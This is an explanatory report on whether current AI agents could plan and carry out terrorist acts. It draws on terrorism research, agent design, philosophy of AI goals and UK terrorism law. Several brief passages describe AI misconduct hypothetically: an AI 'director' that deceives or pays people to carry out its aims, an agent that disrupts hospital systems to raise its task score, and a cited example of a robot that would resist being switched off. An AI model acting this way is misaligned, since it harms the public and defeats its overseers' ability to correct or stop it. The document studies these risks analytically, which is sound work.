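# Whether current AI systems have the cognitive and learning capacities needed to plan and carry out terrorist acts

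## The question and the systems it concerns

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it) that other software runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Companies sell agents for programming and office work. Researchers and governments had already worried for years about terrorists using AI, mostly to write propaganda or look things up. Agents add a different worry, because a system that can carry out a business project with many steps might in principle carry out a violent one. Whether the systems of late 2026 could do that with little or no human help depends partly on their abilities, such as how long they keep to a goal and whether they learn from failure. It also depends on how terrorism is defined and what role the AI plays, and people who disagree about the answer may have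 different roles in mind.

### What counts as terrorism

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. A workable one comes from *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague. The paper describes terrorism as unlawful violence, or the threat of it, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, in pursuit of a political, ideological, religious or similar aim. Terrorists want to frighten people and to send a message to an audience beyond the victims.

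This wording can be compared with 470 definitions by scholars, governments and international bodies, which Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026) coded for 33 elements in *Defining Terrorism*. Violence or force appears in 78.1% of the definitions, a political aim in 70.0%, fear in 51.5%, and purposeful, planned or organised action in 43.6%. Civilian victims appear in only 25.5% and publicity in 24.0%. Lucić and colleagues leave both out of the definition they propose, because attacks on police officers and soldiers can be terrorism and some attackers never seek attention. They also drop the requirement of a group, since individuals commit terrorist acts alone. In a 1988 study of 109 definitions, the same three elements were the most common, in the same order. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the larger collection appears to contain the older one, but these core elements do seem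 stable.

Threats appear in 43.0% of the definitions of terrorism, and in 57.6% of those written by organisations rather than scholars. A threat requires only words, so a language model could very easily meet a broad definition that includes threats. Whether AI systems can plan and carry out the violence itself is a harder and more interesting question.

Definitions also differ over who can be a terrorist. The European Union's definition names an individual or a group as the perpetrator and so excludes states, as University of Oslo's *Key definition* points out, while other definitions include them. Software doesn't fit comfortably into any of these categories. Purpose is a deeper problem. Cardiff University's *Philosophizing about Terrorism* (2022) discusses Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the Provisional IRA abducted from her home in West Belfast in the early 1970s and later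 shot because its members believed she was an informer. Her killing looks like terrorism if they meant it as a warning to others, but they kept it secret, which makes that intention doubtful. The same act may therefore count as terrorism or not, depending on what the killers intended. Philosophers use the term psychologism for the view that violence is terrorism only if the perpetrator meets certain psychological conditions. Nobody has stated those conditions precisely, even for human beings.

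Definitions of terrorism that require an ideological motive are hard to apply to a machine that acts on its own. Cook and colleagues allow that AI might itself become a "source of terror", and add that it need not have such a motive. Under most definitions, the result would then be some other kind of catastrophe rather than terrorism, and legal tests of purpose would be hard to apply for the same reason. These problems don't arise when a person supplies the motive.

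### Four roles for an AI system

Most writing on the subject concerns people who use AI. Cook and colleagues sort the threats under five headings, four covering terrorists or states that exploit the technology and one covering AI as an independent entity. It helps to divide the threats further by who supplies the aim and who does the work.

| Role of the AI system | Whose aim it is | Who carries out the steps |
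|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person's | The person, with answers from the system |
| Agent under orders | A person's | The system, wholly or for the most part |
| Director | The system's; the person may share it or not know of it | A person whom the system persuades, pays or deceives |
| Independent actor | The system's | The system |

The question of whether AI can plan and carry out a terrorist act is, strictly, about the agent under orders, the director and the independent actor. The adviser raises a related question about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with their other sources. An answer to one question is a poor guide to the other.

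An AI adviser can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because its user can act in the physical world, apply common sense and check its answers. It also needs no persistence, since the user returns with the next question. Without that user's help, an agent under orders must keep the goal in view for weeks and notice its own mistakes. It needs no motive, so whether it could succeed depends only on its competence. A director needs no body because other people act for it, but it must be able to get them to do things and keep doing them. The independent actor is the most demanding case, because it would need the agent's competence, a way to act in the physical world and an aim that nobody gave it.

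A finding that no current system could act alone would therefore be little evidence about how well chatbots can advise people, and a chatbot that helped someone may not have been able to act without them.

In October 2024, Cook and colleagues noted that no existing AI had human-level ability in all areas, and that evaluators had found general-purpose systems struggled with tasks involving many steps. The second observation quickly became outdated, and understanding why requires knowing what an agent consists of.

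### How an AI agent works

Suppose a university department asks an agent to organise a two-day conference for 150 people.

The central component of these systems is a language model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, a computer uses the weights to work out a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats. This process produces only text, so a language model on its own can write an excellent email to a conference hall but cannot send it.

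The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, provides the means to act. It assembles a text containing the department's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools: web search, email, a calendar and a spreadsheet. The model might then output a request in a fixed format, such as a search for halls in the city that seat 150 in the first week of June. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model uses to produce its next output. It picks three halls and drafts three emails, which the scaffold sends. Two halls are full, so once the scaffold adds their refusals to the text, the model requests a search for dates in the second week. The loop continues until the model outputs that the job is finished, the process reaches a limit on time or money, or a person steps in. The model does nothing between turns, so if a hall takes four days to answer,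 the scaffold has to start the model again when the answer arrives.

All this text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, which serves as its working memory. Windows have become large. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). That much input is very roughly 700,000 English words. Months of emails, web pages and draft programmes could still overflow the window, so the scaffold drops or condenses older material, and the agent writes notes to a file outside the window that it can reopen later. These notes are an unreliable form of memory. If the agent writes "caterer confirmed" when the caterer has only sent a quotation, every later session starts from that mistake, and the email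 that would expose it may no longer be in the window.

One agent can also delegate work to others. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which a model from the AI company Anthropic coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system, with drivers, windows and a login screen. The claim is the company's own, and software is easier than many other fields for this kind of project because a computer can test much of the work within seconds. An agent organizing a conference has fewer quick tests, and it can't be sure the speakers will turn up until the event takes place.

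The agent clearly learns from this in one sense. If it discovers that the hall's manager ignores email but answers the phone, that fact enters the context window and affects the model's later outputs. But the model's weights don't change. The agent loses the fact if the scaffold clears the window and no note preserves it, and a second agent running on the same model never had it.

Learning in training is a different process. The developer runs the model on text and practice tasks, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error slightly. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights encode knowledge of grammar, geography, programming and much else. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, six months before its release, so any later information has to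 reach the model through the context window. Customers also cannot train this model further on their own examples, since TrustList lists that service as unavailable. OpenAI might later train a successor on records of such work, but that would not help the agent during the job.

The difference between keeping notes and learning from experience matters more for skill than for facts. A person who has organised ten conferences has a feel for which caterers will be unreliable, while an AI agent that has done the same has notes on each conference but the same weights it started with. Continual learning is a lasting gain in knowledge or skill from experience after training has ended. Researchers can test how far a long context window and good notes can substitute for it.

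### The systems current in December 2026

The newest leading models have all come out since October, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists their release dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google, which had released Gemini 4 Argon in October, added Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

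Users reach all of these November models through the companies' servers and cannot download the weights. Other developers publish theirs. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) ranks DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first among such open-weight models for performance at its price. The list omits other developers of large models, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, and will soon be out of date. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined from 7 October to 18 November, and 44 in the year up to then. A careful study takes months, so the evidence on what AI agents can do will often describe a model that its maker has since replaced. An older model's failure is therefore weaker evidence about current models than its success.

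### Ability, disposition, safeguards and opportunity

In the conference example, the agent might fail to pay the deposit on the hall when it falls due for several reasons. It might be unable to use the payment page, or it might be able to but tend to ask a human before spending money. The scaffold may block any payment above £500 that no member of staff has approved, or nobody may have given the agent a bank card.

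In all four cases, an observer sees only that the hall's deposit hasn't been paid. The first explanation concerns ability, meaning what the system can do when it tries and has suitable tools. The tendency to ask first is a disposition, meaning what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. The block on payments is a safeguard. The missing card is a lack of opportunity, which covers everything that depends on the system's surroundings, such as money, accounts, equipment, time and the absence of anyone watching. Each explanation leads to a different prediction. For example, a better model may have the missing ability, but a system without a card will lack that opportunity until someone gives it one.

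Disposition and safeguards overlap in one place, which is the training developers use to make models decline certain requests. This training changes the model's weights, so it shapes what the model tends to do. Developers also add separate filters and restrict who may use the model, neither of which changes the weights. A user whose request is refused often cannot tell whether the training or one of these external measures caused the refusal.

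Anthropic's November release shows that a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply to use it. Fable may block a specialist question that Mythos answers, but because their weights are identical, the block cannot be a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Anthropic also says that Fable's safeguards block legitimate requests about 55% less often than the previous version's did, but this reduction does not measure how much more the model knows.

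According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos model because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it put a model of that class on general sale. The company described the public model as more capable than anything it had released before, but the safeguards had improved.

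A plan written by a model is weak evidence that the plan would work or that the model could carry it out. Any current model can write a plan for a conference within a minute or so, with a budget, a timetable and a list of risks. Models train on text that contains many plans, so they can reproduce the form of a good plan whether or not it would work in practice. To find out whether an agent can organise a conference, somebody has to let it try and count how many people attend. Mythos 5.2 has at least one firmer result of this kind in science. According to Anthropic, as reported by Business Today, it accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells, and such predictions are right or wrong however well the model writes about them. Nobody can run an equivalent check on a plan for violence, so the evidence on ability has to come from harmless tasks that make similar demands.

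## What research on human plots shows about the abilities needed

Choosing harmless tasks that make the same demands as a terrorist plot requires knowing what those demands are, and the plots that researchers have studied closely are human ones. Researchers have measured how long plots took, interviewed participants and read the memoirs of former terrorists. Most of this work is meant to help the police prevent attacks, and nobody designed it to measure how much thinking an attack takes. The evidence on that is indirect and comes from how long people prepared, what they had to learn and where they went wrong.

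### Which plots the records contain

START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Only 15 succeeded completely, meaning that the attackers carried out the act they had planned, regardless of how much harm it did. Another ten partly succeeded. The researchers classify a plot as failed if something internal stopped it, such as a technical mistake or a change of mind, and as foiled if someone else intervened. By these definitions, 82% of the plots were at least partly foiled. Sixteen involved an internal failure, and only six of those failed completely.

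Of the 114 plots whose progress START could trace, 44 had got no further than stating an intention or trying to acquire the means. Nobody knows how many of these would have collapsed without any intervention, so the low number of outright failures, six in 121 plots, is weak evidence that the plotters were competent.

A plot that people abandon in private usually leaves no public record. *Countering Terrorism*, a book from Brookings (2016), describes much of what the public learns about terrorism as the tip of the iceberg, because it covers attacks that happened and leaves out thwarted attempts. In *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) analysed jihadism in Europe and found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether they count plots or only completed attacks. Adjusting for the strength of each state's security services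 did not solve the problem. Even lists of plots miss the ones that nobody noticed, so people who gave up because the task was too hard for them are probably the most under-represented.

### How long people prepare

Smith, Damphousse and Roberts (2006), in *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents*, examined selected groups and incidents in the United States from 1980 to 2002. Planning for a specific act began two to three months beforehand on average. The groups had lasted much longer, with an average of 1,205 days between the first known planning meeting and the incident. The planning average for specific acts is rough, and *Terrorism Databases for Analysis*, a later summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US agency that supported the work, gives it as three to four months.

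Overall averages also obscure large differences between types of group. Smith's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* reports a planning cycle of 92 days for international terrorists and 14 days for environmental ones. The international figure comes from only ten incidents, one of which took several years to plan.

*Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots* gives a longer estimate, a mean of nine months, based on 30 jihadist plots in the United States. It estimates that 95% of plots last between one and 25 months. The researchers used indictments to set an earliest and latest possible start date for each plot, and their statistical model accounts for this uncertainty. They measured each plot until an attack or an arrest, whichever came first, so some would have lasted longer without an arrest. Part of the difference from the shorter estimate of two or three months may come from how each study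 defines the start of a plot.

None of these figures measures how much work a plot involves. Smith and colleagues found only about two and a half known acts of planning or preparation per incident. Even if many more went unrecorded, a plot lasting nine months could involve far less than nine months of work. This difference matters when comparing plots with the tasks AI agents can do, because researchers usually measure those tasks by the hours a skilled person would need. A long plot mainly requires someone to keep returning to the same intention between other activities.

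People who act alone often plan very little. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (2018), Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues coded 198 variables for 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. They found at least rudimentary planning in 71% of cases and a spontaneous decision in 11%. Only 15% of the actors had a military or paramilitary background. Although all were classed as lone actors, 16% had help with planning, 29% had help with preparation, and 62% had contacts with radicals, extremists or terrorists.

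These percentages probably overstate how much lone actors plan, since Schuurman and colleagues mainly chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations. They had police files for only five cases, and one researcher did the coding without a formal test of whether a second would agree. Information on some variables was missing for a third of the cases.

Most of the lone actors weighed practical constraints, and the researchers note that mental health problems did not rule out basic planning. Gill, Marchment and colleagues (2020), in *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, looked for the same kind of reasoning in autobiographies and concluded that terrorists of many ideologies consider risk continuously and rationally. Gill (2017) reports that the same project used over 80 autobiographies and that planning varied widely, with some writers describing attacks as more or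 less spontaneous. Memoirs are weak evidence of competence, because only survivors write them and they may want to seem more deliberate than they were. Still, the reasoning is fairly ordinary, much as people weigh costs, risks and alternatives when they move house.

### Why written instructions are not enough

Research on how terrorists learn draws a central distinction between knowing what to do and being able to do it. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) calls the first techne and the second mētis. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which NIJ describes as the same everywhere and possible to write down in "small, explicit, logical steps". Mētis is practical knowledge that comes from experience and depends on the situation. It is close to what other writers call tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and not from written instructions. Kenney argues that the internet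 spreads techne well but mētis badly, and that this probably explains why Islamist terrorists had made so little use of the internet for training.

The evidence comes from five months of research in Britain and Spain, according to NIJ's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). The interviews included current and former militants, officials, journalists and academics. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concludes that militants learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. Groups that kept their members apart made it hard for novices to learn from experienced people. In groups that did not, the same few people did everything, so nobody specialised. Arrests after an attack prevented the attackers from using what they had learned.

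This research covers one ideology in two countries, and its informants had reasons to be selective. It also predates chatbots. A chatbot can try to answer a question about what went wrong, which a manual cannot do, so a finding about static web pages may not hold for an AI adviser. Trials that measure people's practical skill when they have help from AI address this directly. Kenney's distinction still identifies a likely weakness in an AI system acting alone, because a language model learns largely from text, and techne is easiest to find in text. Holbrook (2015), based on a single case, similarly contrasts online learning as terrorist propaganda presents it with the hurdles individuals face in practice.

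### Aum Shinrikyo

The record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggests that intelligence and money alone do not make a group extremely dangerous. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people, which the journal notes was a small number for a group with such resources attacking a crowded, enclosed space. The cult's biological weapons programme failed.

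The fullest study of the reasons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led the project, which drew on interviews with former cult leaders and their letters. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig stressed that biological work needs a "hands-on feel", and the cult's leading biologist had trained in a different specialty. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, treats the need for tacit knowledge as the main obstacle to biological weapons in general, according to the online review *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

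Aum was unusually persistent. Its members made repeated mistakes and shelved their weapons programmes several times under police pressure, yet, as Danzig put it, "they kept coming back to this". They were much worse at learning from their mistakes, and the way the cult worked made learning harder. Senior members ran the projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara, which limited his ability to correct mistakes.

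Aum's failures therefore have at least two possible explanations. If the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, another group with equally good scientists would also have struggled, but if it was flattery and paranoia, a better-run group might have done more harm. One case is not enough to show which explanation is right, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes how few cases there are to analyse. Some of the interviewees were on death row and speaking many years after the events, which is a reason for caution about their accounts.

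### Why most groups prefer simple means

Few groups attempt anything as ambitious as Aum did. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from another Washington think tank, says terrorist groups are cautious about new methods, which are expensive and may not work. A failure can kill members or expose the whole group. A few familiar kinds of weapon account for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. The brief adds that untrained people often fail even with familiar methods because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation.

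Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, put more weight on adaptation. They define terrorist innovation as a change to substantial parts of how a group usually works, whether or not it makes the group more violent or effective. Groups under constant pressure have to adapt to survive, and early failures can be part of the process. In their account, a group first experiments clumsily with a new technology, then refines its use as commercial products improve. Effective use may then rise sharply until the authorities respond and each side adapts to the other. Groups can also lose capability. The quality of some of Islamic State's weapons fell in 2017 after many of its skilled engineers had died.

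These accounts conflict less than they may seem to. CSIS also calls terrorists capable adopters of technology that others have developed, and Brian Jackson, who studies how terrorist groups learn, argues that groups don't gain new abilities automatically and have to develop even the capacity to learn. The evidence on learning comes from a small number of groups, such as the five that RAND, an American research organisation, chose for a study in 2003 and 2004. The 80% figure counts only attacks that took place, so if complex plots collapse more often, it will make terrorists' intentions look simpler than they are.

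Why groups prefer simple means matters more to the AI question than how strongly they prefer them. An AI system that gave groups new abilities could change what they attempt if they use simple means because they can't do anything harder, but it would change much less if simple means already serve their purposes. CSIS leans towards the second explanation and expects AI to make less capable attackers modestly more competent.

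Some attacks require very little thought. A person can decide on one almost spontaneously, without specialist training or a detailed plan. So there is no single level of ability at which an AI system becomes able to carry out a terrorist act. The simplest attacks still usually require a body, so an AI agent might have far more planning ability than such an attack needs and be no closer to carrying it out.

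### Six abilities

This report groups the demands that recur in these studies into six abilities, though none of the researchers sorts them this way.

- Persistence is the ability to keep working towards a goal and to return to it after interruptions and setbacks. Depending on the plot, this may mean a few days or several years.
- Planning is the ability to divide a goal into steps, put them in a workable order and weigh the alternatives. It includes changing the plan when circumstances change.
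- Learning from failure is the ability to work out why an attempt went wrong and do better at the next one. It includes acquiring tacit knowledge through practice.
- Physical action is the ability to move about, handle objects and judge by sight or touch whether a task is going well. A system without a body would need people or machines to do this for it.
- Dealing with people is the ability to win trust, obtain help and divide work among others. It also means recognising when they are mistaken or lying.
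- Reliability is the ability to get each step right, or to notice a mistake in time to repair it. It matters more as the number of steps grows.

Long projects require much more reliable steps than short ones. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody repairs mistakes. A project of five steps then succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and one of fifty steps with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. People do better than this on long projects because they notice many of their mistakes and try again.

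| Ability | Simple act by one person | Complex operation by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Often low, though some people prepare for months | High: months or years, with setbacks |
| Planning | Rudimentary, sometimes almost none | Many steps that depend on one another |
| Learning from failure | Low; there may be only one attempt | High wherever the work needs new skills |
| Physical action | Essential, but mostly everyday | Essential, often with practised skill |
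| Dealing with people | Low, though some people have help | High: trust, shared work and honest reports |
| Reliability | Moderate, because there are few steps | High, because one error can undo other people's work |

The entries are judgements from the studies rather than measurements, and many plots fall between the two columns. A total for a group would also hide how its members help one another meet these demands. A group can survive one member's poor planning if another member notices it. A lone actor has no such help, and neither does an AI agent working by itself, even when its task belongs in the right-hand column.

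The list leaves out motive because an AI agent following orders gets its goal from a person. In people, though, motive is hard to separate from persistence. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people cannot sustain the drive to act unless they believe they can succeed, so discouragement probably ends many plots before anyone hears of them. An AI agent may not have this limit, since its scaffold can restart it after every failure, however poor its prospects.

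## Arguments about whether AI systems have goals and intentions

An AI system that directed others in a terrorist act, or acted independently, would need a goal of its own, whereas one following orders would not. Writers on AI disagree about whether any current system has such a goal. Some of this disagreement is about words, but the much more important part is about how an AI agent will behave when its instructions don't cover a situation or when someone obstructs it.

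### What it takes to have a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the most permissive account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In his view, a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who knows nothing about weights or tokens can predict that the conference agent will contact another hall if the first is full, by assuming that it wants to book one. Nobody could work this out from the numbers inside the model. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer, which a human player has to treat as an opponent that wants to win. He thought there was no further fact about whether the computer really wants anything.

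On Dennett's account, having a goal is a matter of degree, depending on how much assuming the goal helps predict the system's behavior. One objection is that this counts too many things as having goals, since even a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted thermostats as a minimal case.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. For example, a person who wants to travel to New York buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. They take each step because of what they expect would happen otherwise, so if they learn that the flight is delayed by two hours, they can sleep longer. Carlsmith distinguishes agentic planning from strategic awareness, which a system has if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately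 the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

By this standard, the hard question about a language model is whether it contains a model of the world that guides its choices. An agent that changes its plan after failing to book a hall behaves as if it has such a model. But it may be imitating the many examples of people changing plans in its training text, so its behavior on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence.

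Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a stricter condition for agency, which is that some things must be up to the agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover can do a great deal by itself, but people have prescribed whether and how it explores. On their view, an agent must be able to keep going without help, and its actions and goals must also come from its own experience and learning.

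Their model of an agent has three parts. The agent's accessible history is what it has learned and achieved, its adaptive repertoire is the range of ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the external environment limits both. Together these always influence what the agent does and which goals it forms, and its actions change them in turn. A single-celled organism fails the test because its reaction to light seems to depend on its species rather than its own past.

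Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately leave life and consciousness out of their criteria for agency, so that a machine could meet them in principle. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but thought that adding a memory and external tools might make them agents. Many AI agents now have both. The conference agent's notes closely resemble an accessible history, and it acts differently once it has noted that the hall's manager only answers the phone. It is much less clear that the agent uses this history to form new goals, rather than new ways of reaching the goal the department gave it.

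They also reject Symons and Abumusab's (2024) proposal to treat agency as a matter of dimensions and degrees. Their objection is practical, because people can trust an agent and hold it responsible but should keep fail-safes around a system that has only some agent-like qualities. Degrees seem more useful for judging danger, though, because a system could become very good at carrying out plans long before it formed any purposes of its own.

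In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues make a different sceptical argument. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character may have aims, but the model underneath only continues the text as such a character would. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Unlike a human player, the model had not chosen an object at the start.

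If aims are like the object in this game, a chatbot that talks about its plans may not have any. The argument is weaker for agents that keep notes. An agent that writes "piano" in a file before the first question has chosen an object in the sense that matters for the game, even if its weights have not changed.

### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, cite Shanahan's earlier warning against words such as "believes" and "intends", and try to answer it with a definition that researchers can test. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome by other means would make some alternative action at least as good for the agent, removing its reason for the original action.

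Suppose a garden robot can either water a tomato bed or stay in its dock. It gets 10 points if the plants grow and loses 1 point for the battery power that watering uses. Watering wets the soil, which makes the plants grow, and also leaves the path muddy. None of this happens if the robot stays in its dock. It expects 9 points from watering and 0 from staying put, so it waters. We can test whether the robot intends each effect by assuming that effect would happen whatever the robot did, then checking whether staying put would score at least 9 points.

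| Outcome fixed in advance | Score for staying put | Does the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plants grow | 10 | Yes |
| The soil is wet, so the plants grow | 10 | Yes |
| The path is muddy | 0 | No |

The wet soil example shows that the definition covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues make the same point with a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Under the definition, the robot intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because each helps it fetch the coffee.

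In simplified symbols, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π].

Here U is the agent's score, E is the average it expects, π is the course of action it chose (watering), π′ is an alternative (staying put), and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds for Y and no smaller set satisfies it. Without the last condition, the mud would count as intended, because fixing growth and mud together also gives 10 points for staying put. Fixing growth alone already gives those 10 points, so the condition excludes the mud.

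Testing sets of outcomes also handles actions that have several reasons. If the robot's water also fills a birdbath worth another 10 points, watering scores 19. Fixing either the growth or the birdbath alone gives only 10 for staying put, so testing one outcome at a time would lead to the wrong conclusion that the robot intended neither. Fixing both gives 20 for staying put, which is more than watering scores and shows that the robot intended both.

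The score and the expectations have to be the agent's own. If the water also floods a neighbour's seedlings, and the robot's model of the garden doesn't include those seedlings, the robot causes the damage without intending it. The robot also doesn't intentionally make the plants grow on a day when rain would have soaked the bed anyway, because its choice makes no difference to the result.

These expectations are hard to read out of a real AI system, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour. An observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

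They apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second program, which would have behaved much the same as the first on ordinary levels, had trained with coins in many places and stopped heading for the end once a coin was within reach.

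Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user said "banana" unprompted, but kept trying when the user said "apple". When the instructions stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

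These demonstrations used one old model, and Ward and colleagues don't report how often it behaved this way. The behavioural test is also so broad that a thermostat passes it, because a thermostat stops heating if someone else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth and say that the test suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent. With a language model, the usual way to guarantee an outcome is to add a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence may change how the model interprets the situation or which of several goals it favours. A changed answer then doesn't show that the model had intended the outcome.

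Even so, this result is more useful than another definition of agency would be, because it turns the question of whether a system really wants something into a question about what the system does when it no longer needs to act.

### What terrorism law requires besides harm

Section 1 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* lists actions that can count as terrorism, including serious violence, serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system. To count, the use or threat of the action must be designed to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it. Its purpose must also be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The design requirement does not apply when the action involves firearms or explosives, but the purpose requirement always applies. The Crown Prosecution Service, which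 prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, also presents purpose as a separate condition on its *Terrorism* page.

Purpose is hard to establish even in people. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, gives an example in his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). Police spent two years investigating a 2021 attack at Liverpool Women's Hospital before concluding that the attacker most likely had a grievance about his asylum claim. Hall adds that lone actors' reasons aren't always clear from what they write online, but he still considers the definition of terrorism legally workable.

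Software could in principle carry out one of the listed actions, disrupting an electronic system, because this requires no body. The purpose requirement is much harder for it to meet. An AI agent might disrupt a hospital's computers because doing so raised its score on some task. The public might be terrified, but the agent would not be trying to advance a cause, so the incident would fall outside section 1 however much harm it did. Other laws might apply to the people who built or ran the agent.

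Ward and colleagues' test helps to distinguish frightening people from acting in order to frighten them. If the system would still go ahead when the public was already intimidated, the fear was a side effect. This captures what lawyers call direct intent. The test leaves out indirect intent, a wider notion that also includes side effects the agent was almost certain would follow. The Act uses the words "designed" and "purpose", which sound closer to direct intent, though a court would not have to reason in this way.

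Section 1 does not state whose purpose counts. If a person gives the orders, that person's political cause is the obvious candidate, even if software performs every step. The question is harder if an AI system gives the orders. A person paid to run an errand without knowing what it is for has no terrorist purpose, and if the system has none either, there may be no purpose that would make the act terrorism.

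Acting for the benefit of a banned organisation partly removes the need for a cause. Tecca (2026), in *What would a good definition of 'terrorism' look like?*, a critical article for the campaign group Liberty, presents this as an alternative to the tests of design and purpose. The Act's wording is narrower, since it extends only the phrase "action taken for the purposes of terrorism", not the definition of terrorism itself. The government also could not easily ban a group made up entirely of AI agents because, according to Hall, the law's broad meaning of "organisation" includes any association or combination of persons, and software is not a person.

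### The idea of an AI terrorist

Criminologists sometimes explain crime with routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. It holds that a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory assumes the offender is motivated, so it can't show that an AI system would be. An argument that an AI system might become a "lone wolf" terrorist by taking the offender's place therefore needs separate evidence that the system would have a motive, which is the point in dispute.

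Writing in October 2024, Cook and colleagues associated AI as an independent source of terror mainly with two kinds of system that did not exist at the time: artificial general intelligence, which would rival human cognitive skills, and superintelligence, which would exceed them. They also worried about developers with little incentive to reduce risks, states racing to build autonomous weapons, and AI models so opaque that it is hard to establish who is liable for what they do.

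Their note is two years old, but the bigger problem with using it as an answer is that it conflates general ability with independent aims. A system could match people at every mental task and still do only what its users ask, and a far more limited one could cause harm that nobody asked for.

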